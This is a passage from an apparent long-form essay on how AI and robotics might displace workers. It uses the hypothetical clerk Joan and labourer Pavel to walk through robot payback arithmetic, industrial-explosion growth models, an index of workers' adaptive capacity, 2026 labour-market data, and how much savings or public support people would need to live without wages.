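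So AI agents do not yet employ enough people to matter to Pavel. Creating a profile takes almost no effort, so the figure of 787,000 profiles overstates how many people are looking for work. Still, the imbalance is what one would expect from the kitchen example when a job needs no training and anyone nearby can do it. Some of the work may also help to replace the people doing it. Y Combinator, the start-up investor, lists data collection for robotics companies among the site's live uses, along with an AI-managed laundromat.

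### What robots could do in late 2026

About 5 million robots were operating in factories at the end of 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth but nowhere near an industrial explosion. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but engineers had to program every movement in advance, so the machines suited work that never changes.

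Humanoid robots could in theory take over jobs designed for people. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reported that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were testing a handful or a few dozen in each plant. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

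Amazon has taken warehouse automation further than any other company. It runs more than a million robots and still employs over 1.5 million people, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Wheeled robots bring shelves to the workers, and arms with suction cups sort parcels. Amazon expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. Reaching into a crowded bin is harder for robots. Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, has been in use at sites in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, but Amazon doesn't plan to expand its use until 2027. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

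Amazon may hire fewer people despite those 1.5 million jobs. *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* reported that internal documents estimated automation would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033. Amazon would not create these jobs in the first place, so nobody would be dismissed, but Joan would have fewer openings if she hoped to move from an insurance office to a warehouse. Amazon's advanced warehouses need about 30% more staff for maintenance and engineering, but those jobs require more skill.

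Driving is the physical work in which machines have come closest to replacing people outright. Cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By the company's count, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reported that paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026.

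Waymo's efficiency is less impressive than its safety record. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the regulator's data, that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. The cars also still need people to maintain, charge and clean them, which the ride-hailing company Lyft does for a fee in Nashville, according to *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* (Sriram). A depot cleaner is about as replaceable as a taxi driver, but a depot needs far fewer cleaners than its cars would need drivers.

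Building and care work are harder for robots than warehouse work or driving. An Amazon warehouse has flat floors and standard shelves, and Waymo maps a city before it carries passengers there. A building site changes every day, and a labourer might carry plasterboard up a half-finished staircase in the morning and dig around a gas pipe in the afternoon. In care, mistakes do more harm. A robot that drops one parcel in 10,000 may be reliable enough for a warehouse, but not for lifting people out of bed.

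### What a robot would cost

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks capable AI would soon solve these problems, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades and what robots lack is a competent controller. In Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour, day and night:

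$30 × 8,760 hours in a year = about $260,000 a year

$30,000 ÷ $260,000 = about 0.115 years, or six weeks

The robot pays for itself in six weeks at the price forecast for mass production. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the technical series behind the article, puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

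The calculation also leaves out repairs, electricity and idle time, and it assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. If the robot instead cost $100,000, worked at half a person's speed and had useful work for 4,000 hours a year, it would save $60,000 a year and pay for itself in 20 months. Most firms would still buy it. The main weakness of the calculation is its assumption that a robot can do the job at all, because in 2026 robots usually can't.

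Seasonal work would stay in demand longer. If a farmer pays Pavel $15 an hour for 600 hours of picking a year, a $30,000 robot would take more than three years to pay for itself, unless a contractor moves it from farm to farm as the crops ripen.

Once robots were plentiful, competition between their owners would push the price of robot work towards the cost of providing it. A $30,000 robot that lasted three years at 6,000 hours a year would cost about $1.70 per hour of work. Electricity might add 15 cents. Computing would add roughly 50 cents at the series' central estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, but that estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred either way. An employer who could get the work done by robot for something like $2.40 an hour plus repairs would pay Pavel no more than that for the same work, and he could not live on it. While robots were scarce, their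 owners could charge far more, so his pay would depend on how quickly factories could build them.

### How fast robots could multiply

Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the number of robots would take longer than that to double, because somebody would have to build the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them. Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturing each year produces output worth about half the value of its own buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of about two years, or less with AI managing the work. A humanoid robot's earnings suggest about five months, but including new factories and the cost of building them quickly lengthens that to a year or two. They settled on roughly a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

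Binder did the calculation in much more detail. He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs or the aluminium an aircraft factory needs. He assumed that robots and computers replaced the workers in every industry, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it put its output into building more of itself. He found that it could double roughly every year with no new inventions.

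The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. If factories run their present hours, the growth rate in the technical series is about 0.56 a year, so output doubles in 15 months. If they run as they would in an emergency, the rate is 0.79, and output doubles in under 11 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by redesigning production for robots, for instance by leaving out offices.

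An economy can't grow like this today because new factories would have nobody to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. The first doubling would be slow because an economy geared to consumption makes many restaurant meals but relatively few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity production takes about four years because power stations are expensive and the economy already uses so much power. The next doubling takes about two years.

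Binder thinks those first years might be good for manual workers. Investors would outbid everyone else for construction workers and machinery, idle factories would reopen, and plausibly more people would work in factories than before. Physical goods would become more expensive because the steel and labour that now go into cars and washing machines would go into robots. Building robots would provide the huge demand that was missing from the kitchen example. Pavel could earn well on a building site, and Joan might get a factory job following instructions through an earpiece.

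But the calculation doesn't show that this would happen. It tracks quantities of goods and doesn't include wages. In the detailed version, robots can do every job from the first day, so the extra human workers are Binder's reasonable guess about the period before there are enough robots. That version also holds people's consumption at its present level, which a real market wouldn't guarantee. If Joan were living on a fixed benefit while prices rose, she would buy less. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* added that interest rates might soar, so that people who had moved to worse-paid jobs could no longer refinance their debts.

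The boom would also produce and train the robots that replace its workers. In the model, with factories running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Working round the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 88 million people, roughly half the American workforce. Davidson and Hadshar expect early robots to specialise in making more robots because that work would be so valuable, and fruit farms would get robots much later. Pavel's farm work might therefore outlast his building work, though he would share it with people who had lost their factory jobs.

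Tiny machines that can build other machines would come too late to affect Pavel's wage much, because robots would already have replaced manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar infer that such machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks, since small things are quicker to build than large ones and small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. If AI invented such machines early, however, the years of high demand for manual workers might never come.

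### What could keep people in work for longer

All of this assumes that governments allow automation. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because a state that bans robots would lose factories and profits to its neighbours. That argument is convincing for factories but much less so for roof repairs, which nobody can do from another state. A government could protect taxi drivers, roofers and carers for a long time if voters were willing to pay the higher prices. Protecting fruit pickers would be harder, since shops can import fruit that robots picked elsewhere.

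Firms may also be slow to adopt robots. Amazon bought the company behind its first warehouse robots in 2012, and 14 years later it still needs 1.5 million people. Lyft's finance chief told Sriram that robotaxis would take "a long time" to grow meaningfully, and mentioned hardware, regulation and a public backlash over job losses. Binder replies that AI able to do any job would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because a firm could give it a task without rebuilding everything around it. He adds that a few years' delay is negligible when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, but his question is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. For Pavel, who has almost no savings, five more years of wages would matter a great deal.

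Some tasks may resist automation. Jones and Tonetti, like Korinek and Suh, treat every task as essential, and they call the tasks that hold back total output "weak links". Binder accepts the idea but thinks it changes little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then.

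His arithmetic holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If that task were brain surgery, Joan couldn't help and surgeons would become very rich. If it were crawling under floors to connect pipes, almost anyone could do it with AI direction, which would help growth but lower the pay of people who already do that work. People with few specialised skills would do best if the last tasks needed a very large number of workers with ordinary physical abilities.

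Customers might also insist on a human for some services, and Binder mentions babysitting and singing. He agrees that such services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease. A babysitter can't look after many more children than one could in 1950, but has to be paid enough not to leave for another job, so babysitting gets more expensive while televisions get cheaper. Binder argues that expensive babysitters would not stop factories from multiplying. Babysitters benefit from this effect as long as there are better-paid jobs they could leave for. If machines had taken those jobs, parents could hire a sitter for very little.

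Waymo now carries teenagers from the age of 13 without an adult in eight cities, according to UA.News. Some parents will therefore trust a machine with their children for a 15-minute car ride, but this doesn't show that they would trust one to look after them. Care-home residents would probably insist on human company for longer, but they mostly pay out of pensions, savings or public money, so the number of jobs there for people like Joan would depend on how much of that money was left.

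## Which workers could recover from losing a job

Suppose the insurer dismisses Joan and she starts looking for other work. For decades, economists have studied people who lost their jobs, mostly in factory closures and mass layoffs, and on average they fare poorly. Their earnings can stay lower for more than ten years, and Sullivan and von Wachter found in 2009 that losing a job also raised people's risk of dying. But some people find similar work within months.

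Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, used this research to build an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could get through a job loss. The index covers 356 American occupations, which employ about 96% of the country's workers. They scored each occupation on its workers' savings and age, how well their skills would transfer to other jobs, and how dense the job market is where they live.

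### What goes into the index

Manning and Aguirre measure savings by net liquid wealth, which is everything a household owns except its home, business and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances. People with savings can keep looking for a suitable job when they might otherwise have to accept the first offer. The extra time seems to do little for pay. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) found that severance worth two months' earnings, about what Joan has saved, let people search for longer but brought no significant gain in wages. However, Figueiredo, Marie and Markiewicz (2024) found that a lump sum softened the loss of permanent employment, and that it helped people short of cash twice as much.

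Skill transferability measures how closely a job resembles the other jobs a worker might move to. The US Department of Labor rates how important each skill and activity is in each occupation, and Manning and Aguirre compare these ratings for every pair of occupations. A similarity near 1 means that two jobs need much the same things. They then take an average that gives more weight to occupations with many jobs and good prospects:

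transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × growth) ÷ sum of (jobs × growth)

Growth here is 1 plus the official projected growth rate for 2024 to 2034. Suppose Joan could move to only two occupations. Reception work has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 to hers, and a projected decline of 10%. Care work has 3 million jobs, a similarity of 0.5, and projected growth of 20%. Her transferability is (1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5 × 1.2) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 1.2), or 0.58. This is close to the 0.5 for care work because most of the jobs would be in care work.

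The measured benefit of transferable skills is modest. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016) found that workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had earnings losses 1–4% smaller. Whether the new job is more or less demanding than the old one seems to matter more. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2024) found that people who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with what they would otherwise have earned within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. If Joan's only offer came from a warehouse, she would probably be in the second group.

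The density component is the number of workers per square mile in the places where an occupation's workers live. More employers nearby mean a better chance that one of them needs what a person can do. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues (2024) found much larger earnings losses in sparsely populated areas, even between otherwise similar workers. But Moretti and Yi (2024) found that large job markets helped graduates and people with specialised skills most. That makes sense, since a specialist may have three possible employers in a city and none in a small town, whereas somebody needs a ditch dug almost anywhere. Joan's city of three million is therefore an advantage in finding work, though perhaps a smaller one than it would be for an actuary. (Whether a city is a good place to be in a disaster is a separate question.)

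Age counts against an occupation if many of its workers are 55 or older. Farber (2017) found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2020) found lasting employment losses after mass layoffs among people over 50 and almost none among younger workers, who were more willing or able to move. Joan, who is 46, would have a better chance of recovering if she lost her job now than in five years. But Kletzer and Fairlie (2003) found that even young men who lost their jobs earned 18% less at first and 9% less five years later.

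Manning and Aguirre measure each component in standard deviations above or below the average, reverse the sign for age, and average the four results. For example, an occupation that is 1 standard deviation below average on savings, 0.5 below on skills, 0.3 above on density and 0.4 above on its share of older workers gets (−1 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4) ÷ 4 = −0.4. Its final score is the percentage of American workers in occupations with a lower average.

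Equal weights are simple, but nobody has shown that the four components matter equally. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers in the US Labor Market”*, a response to an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) recommended weighting each component by how much it has helped people who lost their jobs.

### Where the clerk and the labourer stand

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks for which AI has relevant abilities. Manning and Aguirre took their exposure figures from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who assessed language models of about GPT-4's ability. They counted a task as half exposed if the model would need extra software. A job with 20 tasks, eight of them exposed directly and four with extra software, has an exposure of (8 + 2) ÷ 20, or 50%. The percentages are out of date because models have improved so much since then, though the ranking of jobs may be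 less outdated.

Joan's occupation, insurance claims and policy processing clerk, has an exposure of 54%, which puts it in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Its adaptive capacity is 30, so roughly 70% of American workers are in occupations better placed to cope. The adaptive capacity score describes the average claims clerk, and *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a companion report for the Brookings Institution, warns that two people with the same job title can have very different prospects. Joan's age and city probably put her somewhat above the average for her occupation.

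Most workers in exposed occupations are better placed than she is. More exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index from public data and found a correlation of 0.474. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Software developers, lawyers and financial managers are typical examples.

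People in exposed professions have an advantage largely because they tend to have more savings. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with the density of nearby jobs, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Their skills are only slightly easier to use elsewhere than those of other workers, so a shock that reached many professions at once might harm them more than their scores suggest.

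The number of workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt is less certain. In their January 2026 paper, Manning and colleagues counted 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, treating workers in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity as poorly placed. Most were clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, and 86% were women. In the version for the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Manning and Aguirre give 3.3 million, or 2.5%.

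The difference may come from the occupations covered, though neither version's abstract gives a reason. The book chapter covers 300 occupations instead of 356, so some workers drop out and the scores of the rest shift. This hardly changes the number of highly exposed workers below the median, which is 10.6 million in the paper and 10.8 million in the chapter. The number in the lowest quarter is more sensitive, because general office clerks made up 2.5 million of the paper's 6.1 million and scored 22, just below the cut-off. If they had scored 26, most of the gap between the two figures would have disappeared. The chapter's 3.3 million is the figure in the published book, but its abstract was online within weeks of the January paper, so it may come from an older analysis. Joan is in neither count because her occupation scored 30, just above the January cut-off, though she would have about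 as much trouble paying the rent as someone just below it.

Pavel's kind of work has little exposure to language models, so he is not counted among these vulnerable workers either. His adaptive capacity is still probably low, because he has almost no savings and lives in a town of 5,000. The index would not count his house. Manning and Aguirre leave homes out because they are hard to turn into cash and can tie people to one place, while Papanikolaou points out that a home is the main form of saving for many households and suggests testing a version that includes it. Pavel's house lets him live on very little while he looks for work, but it also ties him to a town with few employers.

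Manual workers do not always score badly. Electricians and firefighters combine low exposure with high adaptive capacity. They also have training that Pavel lacks.

### Having few skills is different from being exposed

Exposure figures do not identify which workers have few specialised skills. Interpreters and translators have an exposure of 82%, among the highest in the index, yet their skill takes years to learn. Few badly paid workers have highly exposed jobs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds that 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of American workers are in occupations with an exposure above one half on a standard measure, and only 0.5% on a new measure that takes account of what people use Claude for. Both figures are very small, although Claude's users tend to be well-paid office workers, which pushes the second figure down, and the evidence on physical jobs is limited.

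These measures cover what AI software can do, mostly with text. Pavel's exposure score would stay the same even if a robot could pick plums, so the score can't be used to predict how long he will have work.

Exposure also does not mean that a job will disappear. Papanikolaou explains that much depends on whether AI can help with all of a job's tasks or only a few. Automatic switching did practically everything telephone operators did, and they lost their jobs. Software that fills in an economist's expense claims leaves more time for economics, and may even raise demand for economists. AI can help with all of Joan's tasks, so her position is closer to the operator's. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of exposure measures, argues that they exaggerate the danger where workers keep control over how they do their jobs, but few insurers give their clerks that much control.

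This helps explain why forecasts show job losses falling mainly on lower-paid people, even though higher-paid people seem more exposed to AI. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave shrinking occupations over the next decade. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths, mainly in offices, shops, transport and warehouses. AI seems more likely to change well-paid jobs than to remove them, at least until it can do nearly everything.

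### Whether education and retraining help

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether education helps workers recover from losing a job. Braga (2018) found that Americans with a bachelor's degree lost about 20% of their wages after losing a job, while high-school dropouts lost only 3%. One explanation is that graduates have more skills that are useful only to their old employer. In Sweden, however, Athey and colleagues found that people with more education lost less.

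Even if Braga is right, most people would still prefer to have the degree, because graduates usually earn more even after a larger fall in pay. Someone on $80,000 who loses 20% still earns $64,000, while someone on $25,000 who loses 3% earns $24,250. A degree protects less against machines that replace work directly. Papanikolaou describes a study he wrote with Kogan, Schmidt and Seegmiller on American earnings from 1980 to 2010, which found that labour-saving technology reduced the pay of workers with and without degrees, in both manual and office jobs.

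The same study suggests that some people who expect to benefit from AI at work could lose pay instead. When technology made workers in an occupation more productive and employers wanted more of them, newcomers often earned more, but people already in the job tended to earn slightly less. Older workers and those who were well paid for their occupation lost the most, probably because their pay had depended on knowing the old way of doing things.

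Retraining does seem to raise pay. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under American public programmes between 2012 and 2023. Workers from AI-exposed jobs gained about $1,470 a quarter on average. Those who trained for work that uses AI heavily gained 29% less than similar workers who chose more general training, so a general course might be better advice for Joan than "learn AI". But the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff, so a certificate may have helped largely because employers were willing to consider people they would normally have ignored.

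Many of the growing jobs are hard to enter. Ramírez and colleagues find that only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Joan could not become a nurse on two months' savings. AI may also close some of the usual routes upwards. *Skilled Workers Are Finally Gaining Ground* (2026), from Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that campaigns for workers without degrees, estimates that up to 11 million "gateway jobs" are exposed to AI. These are entry-level and mid-level jobs from which people without a degree have tended to move into better-paid work. An office job like Joan's could once have been a step up for Pavel if his back gave out.

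### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment. The clearest changes were in hiring. A November report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 growth trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the report's finding that companies were mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

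AI can explain only part of this decline. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and very few companies could have replaced anyone with it. The report also mentions high interest rates and the end of a hiring spree during the pandemic, which both fit the start of the decline better than AI does. The figures on entry-level jobs are harder to explain without AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3–8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates might affect some industries more than others, so this difference only suggests that AI played a part.

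A hiring freeze stops a school-leaver from getting a job at the insurer, but Joan may keep hers for years as colleagues retire and the insurer leaves their posts empty. Once she loses it, though, she too will have to apply for jobs, and the other insurers aren't hiring.

Some researchers see little or no effect so far. Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told the US Senate that the early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. The most worrying signs were among young people entering highly exposed occupations, but she considered AI's role in those uncertain. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, compared workers' occupations a year apart. Those in highly exposed occupations switched more often than others, but their rate of switching had been roughly flat since mid-2022 and was lower than before the pandemic.

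That result is good evidence that workers are not leaving exposed jobs in large numbers. It provides little evidence about people who never got such a job, because the method starts with workers who already have one. A low rate of switching might also mean that workers want to leave but can't find other work, which would be compatible with the missing 1.5 million.

Call centres may be a better early test, because much of the work is answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter in the firm's data, which start in 2009. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually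 for less pay. These workers are recovering in a sense, but mostly in jobs that AI can also do.

Other reports on call centres are more optimistic. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported earlier in 2026 that overseas call centre employment was still rising fast, and quoted the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI was helping the industry to expand. The decline began in rich countries, so for a while employment could have been falling there and still rising overseas. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) gives figures from Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, showing that AI handled only 9% of customer conversations alone and shared 76% with a person. Indian employers told the outlet that they wanted people who could deal with difficult calls and supervise the software. A 5.3% fall over nearly three years is also slow,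 considering how capable the software has become, which gives some support to Narayanan's argument about delays.

A Wall Street Journal headline from September 2026, listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page, calls the job market one of the best in years for Americans without college degrees. Labour shortages might keep it that way for some time. KESQ's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) reports forecasts of too few construction workers, nurses, teachers and aircraft mechanics, mainly because birth rates have fallen while a record number of people retire. Between 2024 and 2032, more than 18 million college-educated workers are expected to leave the American labour force and fewer than 14 million to join it. Pavel's experience on building sites would be useful in construction, and his lack of a degree would not matter. The forecasts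 depend on machines remaining bad at these jobs, which is safe to assume for the next year or two but doubtful over a decade.

### When too many people need a new job at once

The index and nearly all the research behind it concern people who lost a job while most others kept theirs. Manning and colleagues expect the index to be most informative when one person loses a job and related occupations stay stable. If AI affected many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available could matter more than anything about the individual.

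If 100 clerks in Joan's city lose their jobs when there are 1,000 vacancies they could fill, nearly all of them will find something, and a clerk with savings and adaptable skills will probably find something better. If 50,000 clerks lose their jobs and there are still only 1,000 vacancies, 49,000 will be left without work, however adaptable they are. Retraining could help Joan get one of the vacancies, but someone else would then miss out. The advantages in the index would still affect who got the jobs, but they wouldn't increase the number of jobs.

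Transferable skills could be the first advantage to fail. Joan's skills are most useful in jobs that resemble her own, such as payroll, reception and secretarial work, and all three are in the most exposed quarter. If the insurer's software can do her job, it can probably do those with small changes. The transferability formula counts the resemblance as a strength on the assumption that those jobs will still exist. Its growth rates come from official projections for the decade to 2034, which could be badly wrong if transformative AI arrived in that time.

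A dense job market would also lose much of its value, because thousands of employers in one city can buy the same software in the same month. Clerks might then move into work that AI can't do. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which has low exposure to AI. An influx of clerks could leave existing childminders worse off, even if AI did none of their work. Pavel would face the same kind of competition on building sites, as the example of the kitchen fitters showed.

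How serious this limit is depends on how quickly AI replaces workers. Manning expects businesses to take decades to adopt AI, according to Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026). At that pace, older clerks could retire, younger people could choose other careers, and the index might remain a reasonable guide. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right that AI might be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, even a fairly slow response from employers could put millions of people on the job market within a few years.

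Savings would still buy food then, whether or not anyone was hiring, but they could no longer bridge a gap between two jobs. If wages stayed low for years, as they do in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, Joan would need enough property to live off, or somebody willing to support her.

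## Living without wages: savings, property, public support and citizenship

A household can live on its property alone if the yearly return covers what it spends:

property needed = yearly spending ÷ yearly return

Suppose Joan spends all of her $24,000 a year, while Pavel, who pays no rent, gets by on $9,000. With returns counted after inflation, they would need these amounts:

| Yearly return | Joan | Pavel |
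|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,200,000 | $450,000 |
| 4% | $600,000 | $225,000 |
| 8% | $300,000 | $112,500 |
| 20% | $120,000 | $45,000 |
| 50% | $48,000 | $18,000 |

Over long periods, shares in rich countries have returned roughly 5% a year after inflation. Joan has $4,000 in the bank. Suppose her pension holds another $36,000. At 5%, the combined $40,000 would bring in $167 a month. She probably can't touch the pension until her late fifties. Plenty of people have less. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, 45% of adults had no emergency fund large enough to cover three months' expenses, and 37% would not have paid an unexpected $400 bill entirely with cash or its equivalent. Those figures cover adults at all incomes, so low-paid workers are presumably worse off.

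Pavel's house is worth more to him than its sale price. If it saves him $6,000 a year in rent, he would need $150,000 invested at 4% to get the same benefit, and he could hardly sell a small house in a town of 5,000 for that much.

### How an AI boom would change the sums

Returns could be far higher than 5% while companies were building data centres and robot factories. Benjamin Todd, who used to run the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects capital to be scarce in those years. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), he suggested that money saved now could grow 100-fold or more.

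Joan would need money to live on in the meantime. Suppose investments return 30% a year, and someone without a wage withdraws $24,000 at the start of each year. A person who begins with $110,000 would have $111,800 after a year and keep getting richer, while a person who begins with $100,000 would have $98,800 and run out of money after about 12 years. Savings would grow only if they began above $104,000. Joan's $40,000 would be gone before the end of the second year, even if she could draw on her pension. A boom therefore helps people who can leave their money invested, and it could make two neighbours who start with nearly equal savings very unequal in wealth.

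Prices matter as much as returns. Suppose $10,000 of Joan's spending is rent. If automation made everything else 80% cheaper but her rent doubled, she would need $22,800 a year, hardly less than before. Pavel would need $1,800 a year, which he could get from $45,000 of investments at a 4% return.

Nobody knows whether Joan's rent would rise or fall. Todd thinks the price of rural land would depend on its other uses, such as generating solar power, while land in a city centre would be a luxury. People might leave cities once their jobs no longer kept them there, which would make her flat cheaper. But they might also stay to be near other people. Food could also become more expensive if data centres took over farmland, as Barnett fears.

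What people owned would also matter. A reader replying to an essay by Rudolf Laine, discussed below, pointed out that cash might lose its value in an AI economy while a power station that supplied the AI would do well. Joan's pension fund probably owns a bit of everything, so it would gain something from the boom, but her bank account would gain only if interest rates rose.

### Whether modest savings would make a difference

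Laine's *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses "capital" to mean both machines and buildings and the money that can pay for them. He argues that money now buys a factory easily but buys talent badly, because talented people are rare and hard for an outsider to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. If AI could replace human workers, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best AI. The rich could then turn money straight into results, while people without money would lose the usual way of getting any, which is to be good at something.

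Laine accepts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, might keep people comfortable, but he fears a society in which nobody can improve their position. He doubts that politics would correct this, because in the past big reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues.

Many readers took the essay as advice to save and disagreed with that advice. One thought that owning a whole planet rather than half of one would add very little to anyone's life. Others thought that tiny savings would buy a comfortable life in such a rich world, or that the important question was whether anyone would still enforce property rights. Laine replied that his point was about the powerful having less reason to care about everyone else, and that he wasn't really interested in whether people should save.

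John-Clark Levin gives the opposite advice in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026). His first suggestion is to take the family trip to Italy now. He argues that if AGI goes well, the money saved by not going will add little to a much richer life in 2040, and if it goes badly, the traveller may be dead. A reader answered that people should build up capital before their labour loses its value. Levin doubted that most of his readers had time to save enough to live on for life, though he favoured an emergency fund. The reader replied that smaller savings would still keep a person alive for longer.

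The reader seems to be right about Joan. If she put away an extra $100 a month for three years, she would have $7,600 instead of $4,000. If she then cut her spending to $1,500 a month, she could last five months on that, instead of less than three. The extra savings might let her keep the flat if the government took four months to set up a new benefit, but they wouldn't help her much if no benefit ever came.

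Levin's argument works better for most of his readers, who are better off than Joan. He was surely right to tell another reader that the difference between having $100,000 and $107,500 invested when growth took off would have no measurable effect on what they might control outside the solar system. But the first few thousand dollars pay for food, and $100 a month is a twentieth of Joan's income, so she would be giving up something more basic than a trip to Italy.

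Todd argues against spending everything because AGI may not arrive soon. Someone who spends 20% more for five years gets an extra holiday or so, but has no pension if the forecast of early AGI is wrong. According to Todd, even a fairly large chance that money will stop mattering justifies spending only 1 or 2% more. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* also recommends something between saving nothing and saving more than usual. These calculations assume that a person has money left over each month.

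### Why governments and companies might stop looking after people

Hardly anyone in Joan's position could save enough, so most people would depend on the state. Drago and Laine argue that states would lose much of their reason to help. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) first explains why governments and companies treat ordinary people well now. A government that builds schools gets more productive citizens, who pay more tax. A company that needs programmers offers them high salaries and free meals. People can also threaten the powerful by voting them out, going on strike or rebelling.

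Then AI takes over the work, and the government's income comes from taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Educating Joan's niece and keeping her healthy no longer bring in any tax, and employers don't need to attract her. As people lose their wages, selling to them stops being worthwhile, so companies make things for other companies, governments and the very rich. A government that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. Ordinary people end up relying on charity.

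This also answers the common objection that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that they will, but worry about who would pay for the school.

They also support their argument with a theory of how weapons affected ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, so power spread more widely and inequality fell. An army of drones would presumably concentrate power in a small elite, as bronze did.

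### What happened in the oil states

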